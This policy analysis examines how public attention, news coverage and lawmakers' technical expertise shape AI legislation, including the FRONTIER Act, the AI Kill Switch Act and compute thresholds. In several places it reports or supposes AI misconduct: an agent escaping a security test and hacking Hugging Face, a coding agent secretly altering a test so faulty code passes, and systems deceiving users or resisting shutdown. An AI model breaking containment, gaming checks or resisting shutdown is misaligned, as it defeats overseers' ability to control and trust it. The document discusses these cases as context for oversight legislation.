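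This model compares tweets from the same week, so it can't show whose attention changed first. Schiff therefore used a second method, vector autoregression, which predicts each group's attention from all three groups' attention in the previous two weeks. Public attention to AI in general and to innovation still predicted later congressional attention, but not the reverse. Public attention accounted for about 9–10% of the variation in congressional attention to AI.

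Schiff's study did not find that public attention to ethics leads Congress, but it doesn't rule this out. Members of Congress sent only about two tweets a week on the subject, which makes a real relationship hard to detect, and the estimate of 13% is not close to zero. Still, the share of congressional AI tweets about ethics rose from almost nothing to about half over the three years, while the public's share rose only from about 5–6% to 8%, so something other than these Twitter users probably drove most of the growth in Congress.

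One series leading another doesn't prove that the first caused the second. Both may react to the same event at different speeds. If a company releases a striking new model, enthusiasts will tweet about it that day, but a senator's staff may take a week to approve a message. The public would lead even if the senator never saw their tweets. People can also react to something before it happens. If a committee announces a hearing on AI, the public may discuss it beforehand and members may tweet on the day. The public's tweets would then come first, even though Congress caused them.

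Schiff warns against a causal reading for similar reasons, but thinks outside influences are less likely to explain a relationship that runs mostly one way. The two examples above would also produce a one-way pattern, though, so the pattern does little to rule out such influences. In a stronger test, news outlets would publish AI stories in randomly chosen weeks and researchers would then track what legislators say.

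The study provides only mixed evidence that the press sets the agenda. Members of Congress tweeted roughly 13% more about AI in weeks when the New York Times published more about it, but there was no sign that the newspaper's coverage affected how much the public tweeted. However, people who use the hashtag #AI are not typical of the public, and many probably follow the subject closely enough to tweet about it without being prompted by a newspaper. The data also end three years before ChatGPT was released, and a politician risks much less by tweeting about AI than by voting to regulate it.

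### Does coverage of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that dramatic warnings about AI serve the companies that build it, because a product that could end civilisation sounds powerful. This is plausible for vague warnings like the one that company heads signed in 2023, which contained no specific legal proposal. It is less plausible for a call to ban superintelligence, since a ban would stop companies from developing it. Companies also get plenty of publicity from stories about productivity, which are much more common.

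Another objection is that warnings about extinction take attention away from existing harms, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Big bang, low bar* discusses the *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Attention on existential risk from AI* sets out the objection and the usual reply, which is that people can worry about both kinds of harm.

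In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans but including 1,500 in the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines about AI catastrophe, five about present harms, five about benefits, or none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how large their impact would be.

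Headlines about AI catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they increased the belief that AI could cause such harms. People rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they saw.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. It did not appear in the larger third experiment, so it may have been chance. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post by a commentator worried about extinction, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes's own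 summary is more careful. She told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

The experiments also didn't test whether attention to one risk takes coverage and hearing time away from another, which is the kind of distraction that matters most for regulation. Participants could rate every risk highly, just as poll respondents can call many issues very important, but newspapers have limited front-page space and committees can hold only so many hearings. Time spent on extinction may still displace time spent on bias, even if readers remain worried about both. Reading five headlines in one sitting also can't reproduce the effect of months of coverage.

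Campaigners who want attention for catastrophic risk may find that talk of extinction moves too few people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern about AI rises when messages focus on jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for advocacy and campaign organisations. Greater concern about AI also doesn't necessarily make it a higher priority for people. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, campaigners can draw more attention to AI by talking about nearer harms, but that attention may not extend to loss of control.

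## How technical understanding changes the laws that get written

News coverage and public pressure can persuade legislators to act on AI, but someone then has to write a law that works. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped from a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. Two days later, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills on frontier AI, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

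Two bills were introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in 2026. The *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte wrote with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would make large developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, follow them and arrange independent audits. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, from the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would make companies keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, which the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use. Neither bill had passed by the end of November. Obernolte and Lieu both have technical degrees, so their bills help to show which drafting problems technical knowledge solves.

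### What and whom the law covers

Both bills take their definition of AI from a 2020 federal statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This definition includes spam filters, but a narrower one could be worse. A law about "chatbots", for example, might not cover an agent that breaks into a server but doesn't converse with people. The bills therefore define AI broadly and use other conditions to limit the duties to a few companies. A drafter who did not know how varied AI systems are might rely on the definition alone and impose the same duties on the spam filter and the agent.

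Obernolte's bill sorts developers by revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It has to meet both conditions, so a company that had spent $3 billion on a frontier model but not yet sold anything would not have to publish a risk plan or arrange an audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need an assessment by a government-licensed outside organisation.

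Revenue thresholds exempt small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. An unreleased model earns nothing and can still escape, as OpenAI's did. Lieu's bill has the same weakness because it covers only companies that offer a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

The kill switch bill may also miss the incidents that Rep. Ted Lieu uses to justify it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, claims that the bill addresses the Hugging Face hack and the Commerce Department's use of export law in June to force two Anthropic models offline. But the department could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident", which must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu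 Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the hack began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that OpenAI no longer controlled the environment once the agent got out. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could still argue that the escape happened during that kind of testing. The bill is no better suited to the Anthropic episode. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, explains that the government acted because it thought the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyber incidents, but weak safeguards are not on the bill's list of covered incidents.

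The bill probably fits the Hugging Face hack poorly because it was written before OpenAI's disclosure, which in Kingdon's terms makes it a solution that predates the problem. The copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure.

Obernolte's bill would probably treat the hack as a safety incident, because it lists "loss of control" of a frontier model without exempting tests. But it does not define the term, so a company could argue that it never lost control of an agent it managed to stop. Lieu's bill defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. That might include a programming agent that secretly changes a test so that its faulty code passes. None of these problems comes from a mistake about how AI works. Finding them requires checking the wording against real incidents, which takes legal skill and time as well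 as technical knowledge.

### Setting a threshold

Laws on frontier AI often identify the models they cover by training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

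Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives the same figure for Obernolte's bill. The copy on Trahan's website prints it as "10✖26", which would be 260 operations, presumably because someone lost a superscript. Anyone who knows the subject would spot this error. The difference between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ looks just as small on the page, and a legislator who doesn't understand the scale could easily vote for one threshold without knowing what the other would have covered.

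A developer can estimate the figure before training begins. For a typical language model, it is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it learns from. An invented model with 500 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens would need about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It would be above the European threshold and well below California's.

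Companies rarely publish these figures, so outsiders have to estimate them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has estimated them for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025.

| Model | Estimated training computation | Compared with the EU's 10²⁵ | Compared with California's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Twice the threshold | One fifth of the threshold |
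| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 50 times the threshold | Five times the threshold |

The thresholds disagree about GPT-4 but not about Grok 4. If the computation behind the largest models grows g-fold each year, the time in years for it to rise from C to a threshold T is

t = log(T ÷ C) ÷ log g

California's threshold is five times the compute used to train GPT-4. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would reach the threshold one year after GPT-4. At fourfold growth, which is close to the rate between GPT-4 and Grok 4, it would take about 14 months.

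By the same formula, the largest models take about 17 months to get from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ at fivefold annual growth. California's higher threshold therefore delays regulation of frontier developers by about that long. The delay is longer for smaller developers, whose models may stay between the two thresholds for years.

### What training computation misses

Drafters often base thresholds on training computation because a developer knows it early and because models that use more of it tend to be more capable. More computation also costs more, so a high threshold exempts most small firms. But Epoch concluded that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training computation than the earlier and less capable GPT-4.5. If so, a threshold between the two would have covered only the less capable model. For GPT-5, OpenAI seems to have put more of its effort into post-training,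 which improves a model after it has learned from a large body of text, often by rewarding correct answers.

Training methods are also becoming more efficient. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation a language model needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, after about 27 months a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to match a model trained with 10²⁶. A fixed threshold would then cover more of the largest models each year but also miss more models with dangerous abilities.

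Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, can also transfer abilities cheaply. The White House has accused China of using it to copy American models on an "industrial scale", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. A model can also often solve harder problems if its operator gives it more computing time per answer, and a count of training operations doesn't include that time.

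Under the EU's law, the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing it. Both procedures need officials who know how to judge what a model can do. A simple numerical rule needs fewer such officials but misclassifies more models.

Lieu's bill instead sets its threshold by cost, covering systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at American cloud-computing prices. Suppose a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations, so $100 million buys 10²⁶. If prices halve, $100 million buys 2 × 10²⁶, and a model that took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train may no longer be covered, even though it is just as dangerous. The amount of computation needed to reach the threshold would change with market prices, even if no official had examined the risk.

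### Judging what companies claim

Congress often learns about a model from the company that built it. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each gave House Homeland Security Committee staff a classified briefing on new models with advanced hacking abilities. At an earlier briefing, members saw how someone could use AI models with disabled safeguards to plan a bombing or a school shooting. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said afterwards that "Congress is light years behind". Staff can question a company at these briefings but can't repeat its tests.

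Legislators need an economist to check other claims. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group's chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. An economist could show a legislator in an afternoon how much those assumptions matter. If the laws slowed adoption half as much as the group assumes, and tax revenue changed in proportion, the saving would be about $320 billion. If they did not slow it at all, the saving would be about $40 billion.

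Obernolte's bill would largely leave it to outside assessors to judge AI companies. A new Commerce Department official would license the assessors. The official would have to decide whether every element of an assessor's plan was adequate, and revoke the licence if new technology made the assessor's methods obsolete. The department would have 180 days to write the rules. It would need people who could tell a good assessor from a bad one, though Congress would not need to understand each model.

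The assessors would also have to check that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each, which nobody can currently do. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and might cause a $10 trillion disaster. The benefits outweigh the risk only if the chance of disaster is below 0.2%, so an assessor who put it at 0.01% would approve the model and one who put it at 1% would not. More technical training might not resolve their disagreement, because it is about a forecast.

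### Keeping the rule up to date

The laws differ in how they can be updated. Under SB 53, a state department recommends new definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself. The FRONTIER Act would require a review at least every two years. At fivefold growth a year, the largest models would be 25 times larger after two years.

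The review could only raise the thresholds. The bill requires officials to consider advances in efficiency, which might justify a lower threshold, but doesn't let them set one. This protects small developers from a regulator who keeps extending the law. But if a cheap model below the thresholds turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass another statute to cover it.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security would update each year which companies and systems the law covers, and it could add unreleased models. It could not change the definition of a covered incident, so only Congress could remove that definition's exemption for testing.

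Outdated rules do more harm if no other legislature can add newer ones. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal to block state AI rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. If training computation grew fivefold a year, it would increase 125-fold in that time. But Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade group, worried that each state would define AI products differently, making it harder for companies to comply.

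### Where legislators can get expertise

Legislators can't work all this out alone. A member of the House can employ up to 18 permanent staff to cover every subject. Committees do most of the detailed work on bills, but they have far fewer staff than in 1980.

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on technology. The office had a board with equal numbers from each party, and it produced about 750 studies on subjects from missile defence to computers in government. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding the office, which had cost about $22 million a year. Critics called it slow and said that other bodies duplicated its work. The law that created the office is still in force, so Congress could reopen it by funding it.

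Some of its work has moved to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The GAO set up a science and technology team in 2019, which has since grown to more than 100 people. The GAO's 2021 framework for holding AI systems accountable sets out practices on governance, data, performance and monitoring. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (DeFranco and Biersmith, 2024) includes the framework in a guide for policymakers, but it is more useful to an agency that already runs an AI system than to a committee that must choose a threshold quickly.

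Fellowships bring experts into congressional offices for about a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run one since 1973, and newer programmes such as TechCongress and the Horizon fellowship place people who specialise in technology. The office gets an expert without paying a salary, but the expert often leaves soon after learning how Congress works. Whoever funds a fellowship can also influence which risks an office hears about. Critics have made this complaint about AI fellowships funded by donors who worry about catastrophe.

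Members also teach each other. The House's bipartisan AI task force, which Obernolte chaired and Lieu co-chaired, brought together 24 members and consulted more than 100 experts (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership*, 2026). In November 2026 a cross-party group launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on its response. It will draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Relying on these contacts may be quick, but some of them will probably work for the company that had the incident.

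Britain divides the work between two bodies. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, writes short, impartial briefings for MPs and peers. The AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, employs technical specialists who test frontier models, sometimes before their release. It can check a company's claims directly, which Congress's advisers cannot do. But companies give it access voluntarily, and because it belongs to a government department, MPs depend on ministers for much of what it learns.

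### Whether expertise changes decisions

Much of the evidence about technical advisory bodies consists of anecdotes from their supporters. Defenders of the Office of Technology Assessment credit it with saving $368 million by questioning a computer purchase at the Social Security Administration. That was a favourable case for technical advice because the question was technical and few politicians had a stake in the answer.

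Technical advice did not settle the debate over missile defence. In 1984 Ashton Carter, who later issued the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, wrote a paper for the office on President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. He judged the prospect of a near-perfect defence too remote to be a basis for policy. Congress gave the programme less money than Reagan asked for but kept funding it for years. Members could accept Carter's assessment and still want the research as a bargaining chip with Moscow or a source of jobs in their districts.

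There is better evidence that legislators who lack resources borrow text from others. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez studied bills that American state legislators copied from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a business-backed group that supplies ready-made legislation. Legislators with fewer resources to write their own bills relied on these texts more. So did legislators who already favoured business, so extra staff would not have changed every bill.

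Publishing a draft can bring in some of the missing expertise. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, credited researchers, experts and advocacy groups with improving it after Obernolte and Trahan released an early version in June. He called the result "a better bill" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. A co-sponsor can be expected to praise the bill, but outside readers can catch drafting errors.

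More expertise does not necessarily produce a law. The House task force's work led to the American Leadership in AI Act, which Obernolte and Lieu introduced in April 2026. The bill combines more than 20 earlier proposals, including voluntary standards. No committee had voted on it by late November. Britain has had its institute since 2023 and still has no statute on frontier AI.

### Does knowledge lead to support for regulation?

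People who want AI regulated often assume that legislators would agree with them if they understood the technology. DeFranco and Biersmith assert, without testing it, that most policymakers cannot judge whether a new AI technology is safe or needs oversight. Officials' ratings of their own knowledge are not enough to establish whether this is true.

Comparing AI experts with the public is a rough test of whether knowing more about AI changes people's views on regulating it. In surveys for a 2025 Pew Research Center report, 56% of AI experts and 58% of American adults worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, although the experts were far more optimistic about AI. Many of the experts earn their living from AI, which may have offset any effect of their knowledge.

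Obernolte and Lieu are a closer comparison because both represent the same state in Congress. Obernolte has a master's degree in AI, and Lieu describes himself as one of three members of Congress with a computer science degree.

| | Obernolte's FRONTIER Act | Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | More than $100 million of computing |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a risk plan, with outside audits | Keep the ability to slow or shut down the system |
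| Government's main role | License the outside assessors | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |
| State AI laws | Blocks new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | No general limit |

Their training seems to have given them a similar picture of the problem. Both bills focus on the most powerful models and mention loss of control, and a government could enact both. Obernolte's bill is mainly meant to prevent an accident, while Lieu's prepares for one. Lieu compares his bill to regulators' powers to recall cars and food, and complains that in June officials had no option "between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world".

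Lieu and Obernolte disagree mainly about whether federal law should limit what states can do, a question that a computer science degree doesn't help answer. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu accepts that federal rules could replace state ones if Congress sets a reasonable standard, but he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further. Obernolte's bill would stop them.

In 2024 Obernolte opposed licences for frontier AI and made fun of fears about evil robots. His 2026 bill still has no licences for models, but it includes a model "evading control" of its developer among the catastrophic risks. His degree can't explain the change, because he already had it in 2024. He may have learned from new incidents, needed Democratic votes, or found a form of oversight he could accept. Two legislators who chose to specialise in AI are too few to show what would happen if all 535 members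 of Congress studied it.

### Ignorance or interests?

The rival explanation for inaction is that legislators understand the choice well enough and disagree about it, or answer to people who do. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the early draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill. These groups employ people whose job is to analyse bills, so they probably did not all misunderstand it.

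The FRONTIER Act's history after the midterms also supports this view. Once Democrats had won the House, Trahan began reworking the bill so that stricter state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her party's new majority meant she no longer needed to concede as much, and nobody had discovered a new technical fact about state laws between July and November. But she also added audits for AI systems that help to build their successors, which could reflect new knowledge about the risk.

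Committee leaders' interests can keep legislators less informed. Some Democrats proposed a special committee on AI, but several incoming committee leaders were reportedly lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. Procedure also slows legislation. Obernolte and Trahan's 269-page draft would have gone to as many as eight committees, so they split it into 11 bills plus the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow."

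Researchers could study whether ignorance or interests and values explain legislators' inaction by testing them on the settled facts behind a bill before they vote. Members who know the facts should vote differently from less informed colleagues with the same party and similar districts and donors if ignorance is the cause, and much the same if interests and values are. A difference wouldn't prove that knowledge changed votes, because members who already want a law have more reason to study the subject. Randomly choosing which members receive the facts would solve that problem.

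The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 is a poor test of how technical advice affects legislation. Every committee lost the office at the same time, while the new majority was also cutting House committee staff by about a third and changing Congress's priorities. Any of these changes could explain a difference in the laws passed afterward.

Corrections to bills may be more informative. If a mistake comes from ignorance, sponsors should fix it soon after someone points it out, particularly when nobody benefits from it, as with the misprinted "10✖26". Companies might, however, want to keep the exemption for testing in Lieu's bill. If it survives now that the press has drawn attention to it, ignorance will be a poor explanation.

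## What happens when legislators are briefed

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether learning the facts behind an AI bill changes how members of Congress vote. One large experiment has tested whether legislators respond to emails about AI, and other experiments have tested briefings on subjects such as veterans' benefits and tax collection. The evidence on briefings about catastrophic AI risk comes mostly from the people who give them.

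### An experiment with emails about AI

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office received one of six messages at random. The messages offered expert information, told a story, or, as a control, only described the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and international competition and one about ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

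Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control, and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers concluded that the two worked about equally well. Engagement meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. The percentages are relative, so if 10% of offices had engaged with the control email, expert information would have raised that to 12.8% and stories to 13.4%.

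Schiff and Schiff say in their summary that stories are at least as "persuasive" as expert information, but a click shows interest rather than agreement. A legislator could read about Williams and still decide that facial recognition needs no new law. The legislator's assistant may also have been the one who clicked.

The competition and ethics versions worked equally well, regardless of the legislator's party. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, which suggests that newcomers wanted help. Offices in legislatures with more staff and resources also engaged more, so emails may do the least for legislatures with fewer, which most need outside information.

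The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when an email about AI policy was still unusual. The same email would face far more competition for legislators' attention today.

### Experiments that measured decisions

Research on other subjects has measured more than clicks. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, briefed members of a southern state legislature on bills to help veterans. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested whether similar information worked when it came from lobbyists. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, invited Brazilian mayors to a session about letters reminding people to pay their taxes. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, included expert findings in a survey of American state and local policymakers.

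| Experiment | What officials received | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelizer | A one-page report and a meeting with a legislative staffer | Whether the legislator cosponsored the bill | 13.5% with a briefing, 8.1% without |
| Camp and colleagues | Policy information from a lobbyist | Cosponsorship or a supportive tweet | No detectable effect |
| Hjort and colleagues | A 45-minute session on research findings | Whether the municipality sent reminder letters 15–24 months later | Up 10 percentage points from 32% |
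| Lee | Expert findings on three policy disputes | Stated beliefs and policy preferences | Moved towards the findings |

The briefings in Zelizer's study are the closest to a briefing on an AI bill. He briefed each of 76 legislators on four bills chosen at random from 16, then compared the bills they had heard about with those they had not. A bill gained about one cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed on it. Zelizer says in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (Grossmann 2022) that he gave the briefings himself as an unpaid intern for the legislature's veterans' caucus, and that discussing all four bills took about 15 minutes.

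The briefings worked mainly on legislators who had often cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor. This makes sense if the briefings removed doubts about a bill, because legislators who were already close to supporting it needed the least reassurance. If AI briefings work the same way, they will turn sympathisers into cosponsors but convert few opponents. They could even widen the gap between the parties if, for example, a briefing on formal regulation of frontier AI won over hesitant Democrats but left most Republicans where they were.

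Bills for veterans are also popular and not very partisan, and in this state no lobbyists represented veterans' groups. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's mind about a well-known issue such as Obamacare. Many AI bills probably fall between these two cases, since few legislators know what is in them but many lobbyists do.

Hjort and colleagues found that information can change policy more than a year later. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, and those who did may have been keener on new ideas than those who stayed away. The researchers therefore had to start from everyone they had invited:

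effect of attending = (adoption among invited − adoption among not invited) ÷ share of invited who attended

A 10-point effect from attending the session implies that the invitation itself raised adoption by about 3.8 points, assuming the invitation made no difference to mayors who didn't attend.

The session might have worked by drawing mayors' attention to unpaid taxes rather than by teaching them anything. Hjort and colleagues think this is less likely, because attending did not increase the use of another common tax policy. But they concede that recommending the letters without presenting the research might have worked as well.

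Reminder letters are cheap, and a Brazilian mayor can order them without persuading a legislature. The mayors also heard about several experiments in which the letters had worked, but there are no comparable experiments on audits or licences for frontier AI. In a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian officials, about a quarter did not change their beliefs even after seeing a study's results.

Lee's survey tested whether politicians reject expert findings that suit the other party. He chose needle exchanges, genetically modified food and rent control because the expert consensus is awkward for Republicans on some of these issues and for Democrats on others. Officials moved towards the experts' view in both cases. *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* (Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, 2024) reran his analysis and got nearly identical results. This confirms his calculations but doesn't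 show that a new group of officials would respond in the same way.

Politicians risk less by answering a survey than by voting. Experts also mostly agree on Lee's three subjects, but not on how likely humans are to lose control of AI. His results are therefore better evidence that briefings can correct mistakes about how AI works or what the law covers than that they can settle disputes about catastrophe.

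### Whether it matters who gives the briefing

Zelizer returned to the same legislature in 2016 and added a second messenger, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues. The veteran met some legislators, and a staffer for the veterans' caucus gave others the same information. Camp and colleagues found that the staffer's briefings raised support for the bills by about four percentage points, after adjusting for differences between them. The veteran's briefings had no detectable effect, even though he knew many of the legislators. The researchers suggest that legislators find nonpartisan staff more credible than outside advocates.

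However, the experiment compared only one campaigner with one staffer, and each had fewer than 30 legislators to meet. The staffer may simply have been better at explaining bills. In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators in a northern state, and the researchers counted tweets in support of education funding. In one of these, nobody tweeted, so it provides little evidence about whether the emails changed anyone's mind.

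Legislators have good reason to discount a lobbyist's information even if every word is true. Suppose a staffer thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI bill would seriously damage the industry, and then someone warns her that it would. By Bayes' rule, she should now put the chance at

pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

where p is her original estimate, a is the probability that this person would warn her if the bill were damaging, and b is the probability that they would warn her if it were not. An invented economist who warns her about 90% of damaging bills and 10% of harmless ones should raise her estimate to 79%. An invented lobbyist who warns her about every damaging bill but also 90% of harmless ones should raise it only to 32%. A safety campaigner who calls every new model dangerous deserves the same discount.

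### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

The most detailed accounts of briefings about catastrophic AI risk come from ControlAI, the group that wrote Alex Sobel's bill to stop the development of superintelligent AI. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), by one of the group's policy advisers, describes meetings with members of the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025.

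She judged that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of tools like ChatGPT. She attributed this mainly to a lack of time and staff. MPs typically have three to five staffers, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and some peers have none.

The percentage is García Martínez's impression, but she also gives examples of knowledge gaps. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she writes that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to do so. She also quotes an American advocate who says that at least five congressional offices were unaware that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers' employees.

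ControlAI asked the people it briefed to support a public statement. The statement cites warnings about extinction, says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. About one in three of the first 70 or so people agreed. Andrea (2026), summarising ControlAI's impact report, puts the figure at about one in two, with more than 110 British supporters in all. The statement does not mention a ban, so its supporters don't necessarily share ControlAI's goal of prohibiting superintelligence.

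The increase from one in three to one in two could have happened without the briefings becoming more convincing, because an MP who heard the case in January and signed in December would also raise the overall success rate.

García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to win. The number then grew steadily to about 40 to 50, and faster after that. She thinks MPs felt safer joining once they saw colleagues they trusted on the list, and existing supporters also introduced her to others. Zelizer's research makes this plausible. In the legislature he studied, members shared offices in pairs, and he estimated that briefing one member had about 60% as much effect on the officemate as on the member briefed. But he warns the effect would probably be smaller on contested or prominent issues.

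Other changes during the same period could also have made later MPs easier to persuade. ControlAI built a tool for constituents to email their representatives, and Andrea reports that more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States used such tools to send over 160,000 messages. *Call Your Legislator*, a field experiment in Michigan, found that this kind of contact substantially affected how legislators voted. García Martínez also mentions sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development. Her own growing experience could have helped too. Monthly counts of meetings and signatures would at least show whether each briefing was winning more support or the group was just giving more briefings.

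ControlAI also has a reason to report success, since Andrea's summary ends with an appeal to donors. It met only people who agreed to a meeting, and García Martínez at first sought out those interested in AI. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have signed after a single email or after reading the news.

The group could measure the effect of its briefings by inviting members in a random order. Before briefing the second half of the list, it could compare how many members in each half had signed a statement, asked a question or spoken about AI in a debate. Briefed members would talk to colleagues who had not yet been briefed, so the comparison would understate the effect.

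### What congressional staff did after their meetings

An American advocate who uses the pseudonym Orpheus had a similar experience but achieved less. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes his 50 to 70 meetings with staffers in May and June 2023. He was then working for the Center for AI Safety, which was about to publish the statement on extinction risk from AI that AI company heads signed.

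Staffers were keen to learn and asked basic questions, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build frontier AI. Few dismissed the idea that AI could cause extinction, and some were already worried about it. But most had no plans to do anything about it. They had about a hundred other priorities and were glad that someone else was working on the problem.

About 10% of the offices were thinking of introducing legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. Orpheus counted only about four staffers, or 6–8% of his meetings, who both cared a lot about extinction and could help move a bill forward. That is far below ControlAI's one in three, but supporting a statement takes much less effort than working on a bill, and Orpheus rarely made loss of control his main subject.

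He also warns that staffers are polite to everyone, so he gave more weight to what they did afterwards. A few sent him drafts or introduced him to colleagues, and two members of Congress met him as a result. Many asked whether he had draft legislation, and he regretted not bringing any. An advocate who brings a bill saves busy staffers work, but also decides what the first version says.

### Lobbying as a supply of information

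Companies supply the same kind of help on a much larger scale. A lobbyist can explain how a model works, point out a flaw in a definition and suggest better wording, all for free. Staff who cover several other subjects may find this more useful than an academic paper. Even accurate information can bias the result, because the lobbyist chooses which flaws to point out.

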